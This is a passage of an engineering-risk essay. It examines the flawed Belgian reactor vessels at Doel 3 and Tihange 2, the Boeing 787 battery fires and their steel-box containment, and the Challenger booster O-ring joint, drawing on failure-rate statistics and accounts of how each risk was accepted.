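With the new formula, the highest transition temperature at the end of the vessels' lives was 115.2 °C at Doel 3 and 116.3 °C at Tihange 2. The limit, taken from American rules, is 132 °C.

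The fracture calculation gives a better reason to accept the vessels. Even fully brittle steel keeps some toughness, known as the lower shelf, and the stress intensity K at every flaw was below that level. For nearly all the flaws, K stayed below it even after engineers applied the safety factor, so those flaws are acceptable however high the transition temperature rises. ORNL identified only 11 flaws for which the transition temperature matters, and their margin was more than 80 °C. This argument holds even though nobody can explain the VB395 results, but it requires correct measurements of the flaws' size and tilt, which inspectors had failed to obtain in 2012.

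### The Oak Ridge review

FANC commissioned ORNL to check Electrabel's 2015 case using ORNL's own software. Electrabel had screened the flaws against half the ordinary ASME limit and picked out 37 for closer study. ORNL used the full limit and found that four flaws failed, all in accidents where the reactor loses its cooling water. It made a three-dimensional model of one flaw that had failed both screenings, found the flaw acceptable and saw no need to model the others. It reported no mistakes in Electrabel's case and concluded that the vessels were sound "with ample margin".

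This is good evidence that Electrabel did its calculations correctly, but weaker evidence that the inputs were right. FANC had excluded the ultrasonic inspection from the review, so ORNL worked from Electrabel's measurements of the flaws. ORNL also described and grouped the flaws using rules that came largely from Electrabel's method, which ASME had by then adopted. An error in the measurements or the rules would have affected both sets of results. ORNL found the calculations of fatigue growth and collapse pressure reasonable but did not repeat them.

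### Protective measures

A brittle vessel is in most danger when cold water reaches its hot wall. If a pipe breaks, emergency pumps inject water to keep the fuel covered. The water cools the vessel's inner surface, but the hot steel behind it keeps the surface from shrinking. This puts the surface in tension just as it becomes more brittle. If the vessel is also under pressure, engineers call this pressurised thermal shock, and the 132 °C limit is meant to guard against it.

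Electrabel reduced the potential thermal shock at Doel 3 by raising the temperature of the emergency cooling water, and the 2015 calculations took this into account. Warmer water reduces the stress in the vessel wall and keeps the steel further from its brittle range. This helps whatever the cause of the embrittlement, provided that the water is warm when the pumps start.

Operators also had to keep within pressure-temperature limits, so that they never put a cool vessel under high pressure. Electrabel had recalculated these limits for the 2012 case. They did not need tightening in 2015, because the new formula gave lower transition temperatures than the old one at the wall depths used to set the limits.

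Before the 2013 restart, Electrabel pressure-tested both vessels while acoustic sensors monitored them for cracking. The sensors detected nothing that needed further investigation, and later scans of three of the four core shells showed no change in the flaws. FANC regarded the test as a check for unexpected behavior, not as proof of the calculations. In 2015 it required new ultrasonic inspections at the end of the next operating cycle and at least every three years after that.

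### Objections to the safety case

Early in 2015, Walter Bogaerts of KU Leuven and Digby Macdonald of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that Electrabel had overlooked a way for the flaws to grow. They said hydrogen from the reactor's cooling water could enter the steel, collect in the flakes as gas and build up enough pressure to force them open. If they were right, the fatigue calculation would be of little use in predicting future growth.

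FANC recalled a panel of four Belgian professors, who held hearings with both sides and consulted three specialists, two of them recommended by Bogaerts. Neither the specialists nor Bel V was convinced that hydrogen could open the flakes. Electrabel had calculated that the steel would absorb too little hydrogen to do so, and had measured almost none left in flaked samples. The panel still asked Electrabel to show that its estimates of gas pressure during cooling were cautious, and to recalculate an emergency cooldown with gas pressure and thermal stress acting together. Electrabel delivered both in October 2015, and FANC ruled the mechanism out.

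Bel V had used the more careful word "unlikely", which fits the evidence better. The flaked steel available for testing came from forgings that had never been in service, so measurements on it could not show how much hydrogen a working vessel absorbs. The reply therefore depended on the calculations and continued inspections.

Ilse Tweer, a materials scientist who reviewed the case for the Green group in the European Parliament, questioned whether the flaws dated from manufacture. She argued that they might have appeared or grown in service, because inspectors had accepted the shells in the 1970s. If the flaws had grown substantially in 30 years, they could grow further in the next ten.

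FANC argued that the flaws dated from manufacture because they still looked like typical hydrogen flakes after three decades of operation and lay in the zones where flakes form. The lack of earlier reports is also weaker evidence against this than it seems. The magnetic tests used before cladding can't detect flaws parallel to the surface, and Bel V noted that the shells might have passed the ultrasonic criteria of the time even with the flakes in them. These points don't explain why finding thousands of flaws in 2012 was a surprise. Continuing to measure the flaws was the only direct way to check Tweer's concern.

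### The inspection record up to shutdown

The follow-up inspections of 2016 and 2017 detected somewhat more flaws than in 2014. Electrabel attributed the difference to the positioning of the inspection equipment, and FANC accepted that the flaws had not grown. Neither vessel had failed by the time the reactors shut down for good, Doel 3 in September 2022 and Tihange 2 at the end of January 2023. Belgium's 2003 law on phasing out nuclear power required both to close at the age of 40.

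If the flaws date from manufacture, the two vessels ran with them for roughly 75 years in total, allowing for the long shutdowns. As in the earlier example of 75 years without a failure, this record puts an upper limit of about 0.04 a year on the failure rate. That limit is far too high to be useful for an accident that safety studies treat as virtually impossible. The repeated scans are more informative because they test the specific claim that the flaws do not grow, but neither vessel ever faced the severe thermal shock that the fracture calculations were meant to cover.

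## The Boeing 787 battery, contained without a known cause

In January 2013, two batteries of the same design failed on Boeing 787 airliners within nine days, and aviation authorities grounded the fleet. Investigators traced each failure to a probable short circuit inside a single cell but never found its cause. Boeing kept the battery and enclosed it in a steel box with a duct to the outside of the aircraft, and the 787 returned to service by May. Electrabel could not do the same with its reactor vessels, because nothing could have contained the accident if one had broken.

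### Two failures in nine days

The 787 carries two identical lithium-ion batteries, built by GS Yuasa of Kyoto. The main battery runs equipment on the ground and provides backup power in flight. The other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail that generates electricity.

On 7 January, a Japan Airlines 787 was standing at a gate in Boston with its APU running. After the passengers had left, cleaners noticed smoke in the rear cabin. A mechanic opened the equipment bay below and saw two small flames at the front of the APU battery. According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the airline had received the aircraft less than three weeks earlier and had flown it for 169 hours. Firefighters took about 80 minutes to remove the battery, and one suffered a minor burn.

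On 16 January, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight to Tokyo. The aircraft was climbing through 32,000 feet when the crew received a battery failure message and noticed an unusual smell, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014). They landed at Takamatsu 20 minutes later and evacuated the aircraft using the slides. Four of the 137 people on board suffered minor injuries. The FAA grounded American 787s the same day, and authorities in other countries followed.

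### How heat spreads from cell to cell

The battery has eight cells, in two rows of four, inside an aluminium case. Each cell contains three flattened rolls of metal foil, with thin plastic sheets called separators keeping the positive and negative foils apart. A flammable liquid, the electrolyte, fills the cell. If the foils touch through a gap in a separator, a large current flows through that spot and heats it.

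Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing company working for the NTSB, reproduced this by denting a charged cell until one of its rolls short-circuited. The cell reached about 65 °C after 5 seconds, 260 °C after 27 seconds and 320 °C after a minute and a half. The separators melt at about 130 °C, so the heat from one roll soon ruins the other two. By then the cell is in thermal runaway, in which heat drives chemical reactions that release more heat. The cell vents when the pressure bursts a disc in its side and hot gas and electrolyte escape.

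The hot cell then heats its neighbours. UL found that these cells began to heat themselves at 62 °C, below the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70 °C. A failing cell also swells, and at Takamatsu the swollen cell very likely touched a metal brace in the battery case, which was wired to the aircraft's structure. Large currents flowed through the case, and the Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that the resulting arcs helped to destroy the other cells.

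### The assumption that one cell would fail alone

The FAA's battery rules did not cover the particular dangers of lithium-ion batteries, so in 2007 the agency set nine special conditions for the 787, meant to provide safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. One required the design to rule out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure.

In its safety assessment, Boeing classed battery venting with fire as catastrophic and required it to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. It classed venting without fire as hazardous and limited it to once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing identified overcharging as the only known cause of fire and designed the charging system to prevent it. It assumed that an internal short circuit would make only one cell vent, and that the aircraft's ventilation would remove the smoke.

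This assumption rested largely on a single test. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a charged battery to short-circuit the cell. It vented smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), Boeing then proposed a certification plan without a test for internal short circuits, and the FAA approved it. Both believed that only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature. Boeing's safety assessment did not state the assumption that a failure would stay in one cell, so reviewers at Boeing and the FAA could not easily challenge it.

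GS Yuasa had used a preproduction battery at the mild temperature of the equipment bay, and had not earthed the case (connected it electrically to the aircraft's structure) as in the real installation. American and Japanese investigators later repeated the nail test on the original design under other conditions:

| Nail test | Case earthed? | Starting temperature | Did other cells fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
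| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical of the bay (10–15 °C) | No |
| NTSB | Yes | 11–14 °C | No |
| NTSB | No | 70 °C | Yes, all of them |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 30 °C | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 30 °C | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 70 °C | Yes |

GS Yuasa had chosen the mildest combination in the table. But the failure did not spread in the NTSB's cool, earthed test either, although the one in Boston spread at a similar temperature. The NTSB's setup left out some of the electrical connections between the battery and the aircraft. Chance may also have played a part, because a single test can miss spreading that happens only some of the time.

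Two earlier test failures had been warnings. In November 2006 a development battery caught fire at the company that made the charger, probably after an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. In 2009 a single cell vented during another test, most likely because of an internal short circuit. Both times Boeing's suppliers improved the protection against improper charging, and the FAA knew of both events.

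The Boston incident also revealed a common-cause failure in the plan for removing smoke. The valves that should have directed smoke out of the aircraft ran on electricity, and the APU was the only source of power at the time. When the APU battery failed, the APU shut down and the valves lost power.

### Predicted and actual failure rates

Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. By 16 January 2013, the 50 aircraft in service had flown 51,662 hours. Rounding this up to 52,000 gives:

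- Expected number of ventings: 52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052.
- Actual number compared with expected: 2 / 0.0052 = about 385 times as many.
- Chance of two or more if the prediction had been right: 1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) = 0.0000135, or about 1 in 74,000.

The last line uses the Poisson formula, which applies to independent events that occur at a constant rate. Two failures are too few to estimate the true rate closely, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about one venting in 7,000 hours to one in 215,000. But even one in 215,000 is about 47 times the predicted rate.

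The prediction came from about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed in service. The calculation itself may have been reasonable. If each cell had run for two years, together they would have run for about 245 million hours without a failure. The 3/*T* rule given earlier would then put the failure rate below one in 82 million hours per cell, or about one in 10 million hours for a battery of eight cells.

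The weak step was applying the figure to an aircraft. GS Yuasa judged industrial and aircraft use to be similar, but the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing them. For example, an industrial cell on the ground does not go through the pressure changes of a climb to cruising altitude. Millions of hours of good experience are weak evidence of how the cells perform in conditions they were not exposed to.

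### A short circuit without a cause

The NTSB ruled out overcharging, outside heat and a short circuit in the wiring as causes of the Boston failure. It traced the start to one of two neighbouring cells, but the heat had destroyed any evidence of the original fault, leaving several possible causes.

Workers at GS Yuasa's factory wound the foils into round rolls and then flattened them, which left wrinkles. Wrinkles can cause lithium metal to collect on the foil, which can eventually cause a short circuit. When laboratories took apart cells from the Boston aircraft's other battery, which had not failed, they found wrinkles with what appeared to be lithium metal beside them. Welding near open cells at the factory also produced metal particles that could get inside. The scans used for final inspection were too coarse to show many such defects.

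Another possibility was heat from normal use. When UL simulated repeated starts of the APU, a poor joint in one cell reached 157 °C, hot enough to melt the separator nearby. The battery's monitoring system could miss this because its temperature sensors were on two of the metal bars that linked the cells, and those bars stayed cooler.

The Japan Transport Safety Board also thought that cold weather had possibly contributed, but could not establish how. Both failures, and a third a year later, happened in January to aircraft based in Japan, and the board noted that low temperatures favour deposits of lithium metal.

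### Protection at three levels

By April 2013 the investigators still had no cause. The FAA (2013) nevertheless allowed the 787 to return to service once airlines had made a set of changes, which it required through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to aircraft operators. Boeing and the FAA had considered every potential cause they could identify, and the changes addressed the problem at three levels:

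| Level | Main changes | What has to be true for them to work |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Electrical insulation around each cell, locking nuts on terminals, drainage, a narrower voltage range, changes to manufacturing and acceptance tests | At least one change must address the real cause |
| Battery | Insulation between cells, heat-resistant sleeves on the wiring, vents in the case | The cause can be anything that does not make several cells fail together |
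| Aircraft | Sealed steel enclosure, titanium duct to the outside | The cause can be anything, if the enclosure and duct can handle the heat, pressure and gas |

The changes to the cells were informed guesses. For example, Boeing added drainage because its tests had shown that condensation could form inside the battery and that moisture could short-circuit a cell, but the damage in the moisture test did not match the damage to the Boston battery.

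To keep a failure from spreading, Boeing put more space between the cells and added ceramic plates as heat shields, according to the trade publication FlightGlobal. These safeguards depend on the cells failing one at a time, which is likely but not certain. Cells could fail together because they share a manufacturing history and operating conditions. All eight cells in the Boston battery came from the same manufacturing lot, and all the cells in a battery get cold at the same time.

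The enclosure is there in case the insulation fails. A thin metal disc separates the enclosure from the duct. If the battery overheats, the disc opens and the gases leave the aircraft through the duct. Unlike the old smoke system, this does not need electrically driven valves. The FAA also required operators to replace the discs during regular maintenance. It estimated that the whole modification would cost about $465,000 per aircraft.

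An engineer following the military order of precedence would first have considered another kind of battery. Other airliners used nickel-cadmium batteries, and the FAA had written in 2006 that lithium-ion batteries were significantly more prone to internal failures that end in thermal runaway. The steel enclosure ranks two steps lower, as an added safety device. But it was available within months, and the FAA wanted to end the grounding quickly because of the cost to airlines.

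Boeing and its contractors ran more than 40 kinds of laboratory and aircraft tests to understand how the battery could fail and to support the redesign. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, Boeing's tests included a full-battery venting with the enclosure and duct. FAA specialists observed the certification tests. In May 2014, the NTSB recommended that future batteries be tested by forcing one cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as on the aircraft and under the conditions that give the worst result, to show that the installation deals with the consequences. The NTSB considered Boeing's description of its 787 tests consistent with this recommendation.

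### Narita, January 2014, and later failures

On 14 January 2014, a technician in the cockpit of a parked Japan Airlines 787 at Narita, near Tokyo, saw white smoke rising from under the fuselage. The main battery had the new design and had flown for 2,686 hours. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) found that one cell had overheated and vented. The other seven still worked, although heat had damaged part of the separator in the cell next to the overheated one. There was electrolyte inside the enclosure and brown residue around the vent on the aircraft's underside, but the equipment bay was clean.

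The bureau concluded that the measures to stop the failure from spreading and to protect the aircraft had worked, and only the measures to prevent overheating had failed. That conclusion is fair for the insulation, but the enclosure had an easier test because it had to handle smoke and electrolyte from one cell instead of eight.

This time investigators had seven intact cells to examine, and they still could not explain the failure. All four cells they took apart had wrinkles. Three contained metal particles, which might have got in when the investigators opened the cells, and one had a tiny deposit that was possibly lithium. But these cells had been working normally, so the bureau could not say that any of these defects had caused the short circuit.

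Another 787 battery failed on 13 November 2017, as a United Airlines flight was descending towards Paris. The crew received a warning that the main battery was overheating, according to AeroInside's *United B788 near Paris on Nov 13th 2017, main battery overheated* (2017). According to *Boeing Dreamliner's Lithium-Ion Battery Fails On United Flight To Paris*, technicians found fluid dripping from the vent system after landing. Boeing described the problem as a fault in a single cell and said that it had not endangered the flight.

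Other cells may have vented without attracting attention. *The 787 battery incident you probably didn't hear about* notes that the NTSB does not necessarily track such events, so press reports are a poor guide to how often cells have failed since.

### A contained failure or an unreliable battery

Boeing said after Narita that its improvements "appear to have worked as designed", FlightGlobal reported. On this view, a cell that vents inside a steel box is a maintenance problem, because the aircraft loses a battery but the passengers are in no danger, whatever caused the failure.

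Japanese officials were less satisfied. The Civil Aviation Bureau agreed that the aircraft had remained safe, but in December 2014 it asked Boeing to study the possible causes further and speed up improvements to the cells, for the public's peace of mind. Boeing replied that it remained confident in the battery and was still working on reliability, FlightGlobal reported. The Japan Transport Safety Board had already asked the FAA to review the predicted failure rate, because three cells had overheated in less than 250,000 flight hours.

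These figures give little support to the idea that the changes to the cells had solved the problem. About 198,000 of the 250,000 hours came after the first two failures. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one venting in that time was about 1 in 50. The actual rate may have fallen after the first two failures, but may also have stayed the same. At a constant rate, there would still be an 11 percent chance that at least two of the three failures would fall in the first 52,000 hours.

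The cell failure rate matters even if the containment is good, because each venting is another chance for the containment to fail. To meet Boeing's limit of one battery fire in a billion flight hours, the insulation and the enclosure together can fail to contain at most 1 venting in 100 if a cell vents once in 10 million hours. If a cell vents once in 100,000 hours, which is close to the actual record up to Narita, they can fail at most 1 time in 10,000. Two well-publicised successes are too few to show that they are that reliable. The case for the battery therefore rests on the tests of the enclosure and on how much damage eight cells can do.

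### Why containment suited this component

The 787 battery can do only a limited amount of damage because it stores about 2.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity (75 ampere-hours at 29.6 volts), plus the chemical energy in a fixed quantity of electrolyte and other materials. Engineers can set fire to a whole battery on the ground, measure the heat, pressure and gas it produces, and build an enclosure to withstand them. They can repeat the test with as many batteries as they like, which nobody could do with the vessel of a working reactor.

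Such a test also has to prove less than the 2006 nail test. To show that a failure will never spread, engineers would have to cover every combination of temperature, charge and wiring that might make it spread. To test an enclosure, they can start with a battery in which the failure has already spread. They still have to judge which conditions are worst, but they don't need to know how the battery got into that state. An industry guideline in use when the FAA certified the 787 had suggested this approach. The NTSB notes that it advised designers who rely on a critical assumption to consider showing that the design limits the harm if the assumption is wrong.

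It helped that the crew can usually do without the battery. The 787 has six generators, four on the engines and two on the auxiliary power unit, so the crew can let a failed battery burn itself out. Boeing now advises firefighters to stand by and let the battery vent, whereas in Boston they had to enter a smoke-filled bay.

However, containment does not replace the lost power. At Narita the battery still delivered 27 volts after one cell failed, which the Civil Aviation Bureau considered enough for continued flight. But at Takamatsu the switch that connects the battery to the aircraft had opened unexpectedly, very likely because a cell had vented. The Japan Transport Safety Board asked the FAA to assess the possible effects of this in flight, including the risk of losing all electrical power. The main battery is meant to keep essential instruments running if all six generators fail, but it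 cannot do this if it has already failed, even if the steel box contained the failure.

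## The Space Shuttle booster joint and its backup seal

On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the Space Shuttle Challenger's two solid rocket boosters. The vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known since 1977 that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. NASA kept the joint and relied on a second rubber seal behind the first. The joint had no equivalent of the steel box Boeing put around its battery, so if both seals failed, flame could reach a tank of liquid hydrogen.

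President Reagan appointed a commission under former Secretary of State William Rogers to find the cause of the Challenger accident. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, described nine years of memos, tests and reviews in which the joint's defect became an accepted risk.

### How the joint was meant to seal

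Each booster's motor was a stack of four steel segments packed with solid fuel. Crews connected the segments at the launch site, so engineers called the three connections field joints. Each Shuttle had two boosters and therefore six field joints. At each joint, the bottom rim of the upper segment, called the tang, slid into the clevis, a U-shaped channel around the top of the lower segment. Two O-rings, loops of rubber about 7 mm thick, sat in grooves in the clevis and pressed against the tang. Putty on the inner side shielded the O-rings from the burning fuel.

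At ignition, the rising pressure would push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the first O-ring into the gap between the steel parts. If that ring leaked, the gas would press the second ring into place in the same way. The second ring also made leak testing easy, because crews could pump air between the rings without pressurising the whole motor.

Thiokol based the joint on that of the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had a very good record with one ring per joint. Thiokol added a second ring, which looked like a clear improvement, and NASA's selection board praised it. In the Titan, tightly fitting insulation kept most of the pressure off the ring, but Thiokol's rings had to take the full pressure with only putty in front of them.

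### One movement, two rings

In 1977, Thiokol filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. The case was strong enough, but the tang and the inner leg of the clevis bent away from each other, although Thiokol had calculated that they would close together. Engineers called this joint rotation. It opened the gap at the first ring by up to 1.3 mm in the test. For the joint that failed on Challenger, the Rogers Commission estimated that the gap opened by up to 0.7 mm at the first ring and 0.4 mm at the second within 0.6 seconds of ignition.

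The rings therefore had to seal before the steel moved away from them. Gas reached the second ring, the backup, only after the first had failed, and by then the gap might already be open. In August 1985, Thiokol told NASA that the second ring would seal during the first 0.17 seconds. After that, it was less likely to seal, and from 0.33 to 0.6 seconds the chance was slight.

Cold weather made this worse for both rings. Squeezed rubber springs back when the steel moves away, but cold rubber does so slowly. In early 1985, Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates and drew the plates apart at roughly the speed of the opening joint:

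- At 100 °F (38 °C), the ring stayed in contact.
- At 75 °F (24 °C), it lost contact for 2.4 seconds.
- At 50 °F (10 °C), it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

Gas pressure can compensate for rubber that springs back slowly by pushing the ring into the gap, which helps to explain why joints sealed on many flights at around 75 °F. After the accident, investigators tested this on small rigs that reproduced the gap and the pressure. With a starting gap of 0.1 mm, the average they estimated for the failed joint, the rings did not seal at 25 °F (−4 °C) and sealed consistently without leaking only at 55 °F (13 °C) and above. With a gap of 0.5 mm, they usually sealed even at 25 °F. The tighter fit was worse because the squeezed ring filled its groove and left no room for gas to get behind it. NASA and Thiokol had responded to joint rotation with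 thicker shims and larger rings, which squeeze the rubber harder, so these changes may have made the problem worse in cold weather.

The coldest part of the failed joint was at about 28 °F (−2 °C) at launch. A U.S. House of Representatives committee noted that the joint's second ring had passed a leak test 28 days before launch, but concluded that the ring had since come unseated, either because the joint rotated while the rubber was stiff or because rainwater had frozen inside the joint. A constant beta factor, the share of failures common to both rings, fits such a joint badly because that share depended on the weather and the milliseconds since ignition.

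### From redundant to waived, 1977 to 1983

Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, took the 1977 test more seriously than Thiokol did. That October, Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable and that redesigning the tang was the best long-term solution. He also drafted two memos that his colleague John Miller signed and sent to a superior in January 1978 and January 1979. The second warned that the backup ring could lose contact with the tang altogether. The Rogers Commission found no reply. Ray also consulted two O-ring manufacturers, and officials at one suggested considering a different type of seal.

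Thiokol questioned the measurements of joint rotation. The two sides eventually agreed to settle the matter with a "referee" test, but had not finished it when Challenger flew.

In November 1980, NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning its failure could destroy the vehicle but it had a backup. NASA noted in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. After further tests, Marshall's managers accepted in December 1982 that the backup ring stopped working above that pressure, and they changed the classification to Criticality 1.

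The joint now violated a NASA rule that such systems must be designed so that the mission could still end safely after a failure. NASA headquarters waived the rule on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. In its written justification for flying with one working ring, Thiokol cited the Titan's record, its own tests, and a measurement suggesting that the second ring would stay in contact after all.

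Many of those involved still counted on the second ring as a backup. Glynn Lunney, a senior Shuttle manager who approved the waiver, told the Commission that he had expected to have two seals most of the time. Marshall's managers thought the second ring would fail only if the parts fit together unusually badly. That opinion may have been defensible in 1983, but neither the waiver nor the new classification mentioned it, so nobody had to defend it. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still called the joint 1R long after the change.

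### Survived damage as evidence of margin

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned away part of one. More damage followed, both in the field joints and in the joint between the motor and its nozzle, which also had two rings. The reasons for continuing to fly changed as the damage got worse:

| Flight | Damage | Reason for flying again |
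|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 1.3 mm burned off the first ring in a field joint | None given; the next flight's readiness review did not discuss it |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Erosion could not exceed 2.3 mm, and a ring with 2.4 mm missing had sealed in a test |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas past the first ring in two field joints, and heat damage to one second ring | Brief exposure and a backup ring |
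| 51-B, April 1985 | Nozzle joint: first ring eroded by 4.3 mm and never sealed; second ring eroded by 0.8 mm | Blamed on a weak leak test, which NASA then strengthened |

The calculated limit of 2.3 mm assumed that the first ring had already sealed and that a narrow jet of gas was hitting it. On 51-B the ring had not sealed, so gas kept flowing around it and eroded it by nearly twice that limit. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that this should have cast doubt on the same analysis for the field joints. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, replied that a stronger leak test had dealt with the cause.

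Mulloy also told the Commission that the field joints had a wide margin. The worst erosion in those joints was 1.3 mm, and tests showed that a ring could lose 3.2 mm and still seal, a factor of about two and a half. But the design allowed for no erosion. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to finding a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam and claiming a safety factor of three. He also compared the flights to Russian roulette, because each safe return encouraged managers to lower their standards a little.

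The Shuttle's record of flights without a loss was weak evidence in any case. By January 1986, it had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle, which under the 3/*T* rule given earlier rules out only a loss rate above about 1 in 8. None of those launches took place with the joints below 53 °F (12 °C). The damage was much more informative, since it showed that the gas often got through the first line of protection and sometimes reached the second.

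The leak test could cause the erosion it was meant to guard against, as Mulloy agreed. Marshall and Thiokol raised the test pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch (psi) because putty could hide a leaking ring at lower pressures. The higher-pressure air left holes in the putty, through which hot gas could jet onto the rubber rings. At the nozzle joint, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent at the lowest test pressure to 88 percent at the highest.

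After 51-B, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for every later flight. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although the company was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." Five days before the Challenger launch, Marshall's staff marked the problem closed, which Mulloy later called a mistake.

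### What the earlier flights showed about temperature

On the evening of 27 January, engineers and managers from Thiokol and NASA argued by telephone for three hours about the effect of cold. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31 °F (−1 °C). Their plot of the flights with damaged field joints formed a rough U, with damage at 53 °F and at 75 °F, and some participants concluded that temperature made no difference. According to Cherry's *Challenger*, which reprints the introduction to a 1989 paper by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, they had left out the undamaged flights because they believed these contributed no information.

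With the missing flights included, the link between cold and damage becomes clear. Simonoff (1999) lists the 23 flights whose boosters NASA recovered. All four flights with joints at 63 °F (17 °C) or colder had damaged field-joint rings, compared with only 3 of the 19 at 66 °F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

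Using data from these flights, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with conditions, and found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31 °F and about 2 percent at 60 °F (16 °C).

Hoadley had also sat on the committee that wrote the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). An appendix, *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, works through a similar calculation from the same flights. The probability *p* that gas erodes the first ring in a field joint, at temperature *t* in °F and the highest leak-test pressure, is

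ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 8.3 − 0.17*t*

This gives 0.95 at 31 °F and 0.13 at 60 °F. A catastrophe needs three more steps:

- Gas gets past the eroded first ring: 7 of 24 cases, or 0.292.
- It then erodes the second ring: 2 of 7 cases, or 0.286.
- The eroded second ring fails: an unknown probability, *A*, because this had never happened.

At 31 °F, the product for one joint is 0.95 × 0.292 × 0.286 × *A*, or about 0.079*A*. For six joints, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.079*A*)⁶. If *A* is 0.29, this chance is 13 percent, and the same calculation at 60 °F gives about 2 percent, matching both of the 1989 figures.

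These figures are rough because the coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer than the forecast. The 90 percent confidence interval for *p* at 31 °F ran from 0.5 to 1. With *A* set at 0.25, the National Research Council gave an interval of 1 to 12 percent for the whole mission. In the calculation, cold also affects only the first step. The committee found no significant effect of temperature on the next two steps, but with so few cases it could easily have missed one, and Thiokol's tests had shown that cold slows the second ring as well. So the true risk at 31 °F may well have been higher than 13 percent.

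The committee also found no significant effect of leak-test pressure on erosion in the field joints, although damage looked more common after the pressure was raised. The four coldest flights had all followed tests at the higher pressure. Without those flights, 2 of 11 field-joint records at the higher pressure show damage, compared with 1 of 8 at the lower pressures. The nozzle joints provide much stronger evidence that the leak test contributed to damage.

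A warmer launch day would have reduced the danger considerably, but a temperature limit could not have made this joint safe, because a 2 percent chance of losing the crew is still very high. NASA had little tradition of estimating such probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

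### Gradual acceptance or overruled engineers

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of these decisions in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that when something unexpected happened, engineers and managers analysed it, judged it acceptable and used that judgment as the starting point for the next case. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Each step looked reasonable to the people who took it, so nobody had to decide to accept the whole change. In her account, managers did not knowingly break the rules or gamble with lives to keep to a schedule.

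Much of the record supports her. Thiokol's engineers helped write the justifications for flying. On a call in June 1984, Marshall told engineers including Roger Boisjoly that design changes were necessary, and they decided they could not agree. A year later, in *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, Boisjoly (1985) described the "mistakenly accepted position" as flying "without fear of failure" while engineers looked for a solution.

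But Boisjoly wrote that memo to end the practice. After 51-B, he thought it was a "jump ball" whether a field joint would survive if its first ring failed to seal, and he warned of loss of life. In October 1985, his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report on the repair team's slow progress with the word "HELP!" According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, Thiokol engineers testified that they had warned Marshall the night before the launch about the cold, and that company executives and Marshall managers had rejected their calls for a delay. Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53 °F. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know of this advice or of the engineers' continued opposition.

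Vaughan's account is therefore more convincing up to 1984 than for the last year, when several of the people closest to the joint no longer regarded the damage as normal. Critics also object that it spreads responsibility so widely that no individual seems to have any. Managers had choices, such as whether to keep waiving the launch constraint. They also condensed the evidence they passed up to headquarters. After 51-C, an 18-page briefing at Marshall mentioned the effect of cold, but the review at headquarters received one page that left it out and cited the backup ring as a reason to fly.

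The engineers' accounts have gaps too. Ebeling believed that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but admitted that the people he had told were "not the right people". On the night before Challenger's launch, nobody produced a plot of all the flights.

Marshall and Thiokol each urged caution at different times. In 1977, Marshall's engineers wanted a new design and Thiokol resisted, while in January 1986 Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait and Marshall's managers objected. Both times, the people asking for change had to prove the danger, while everyone else could point out that the joint had not yet failed. Boisjoly later wrote in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organisation had changed its approach to risk enough. NASA had also come to accept insulating foam striking the Shuttle in flight before a foam strike to the wing led to the loss of Columbia in 2003.

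### The redesigned joint

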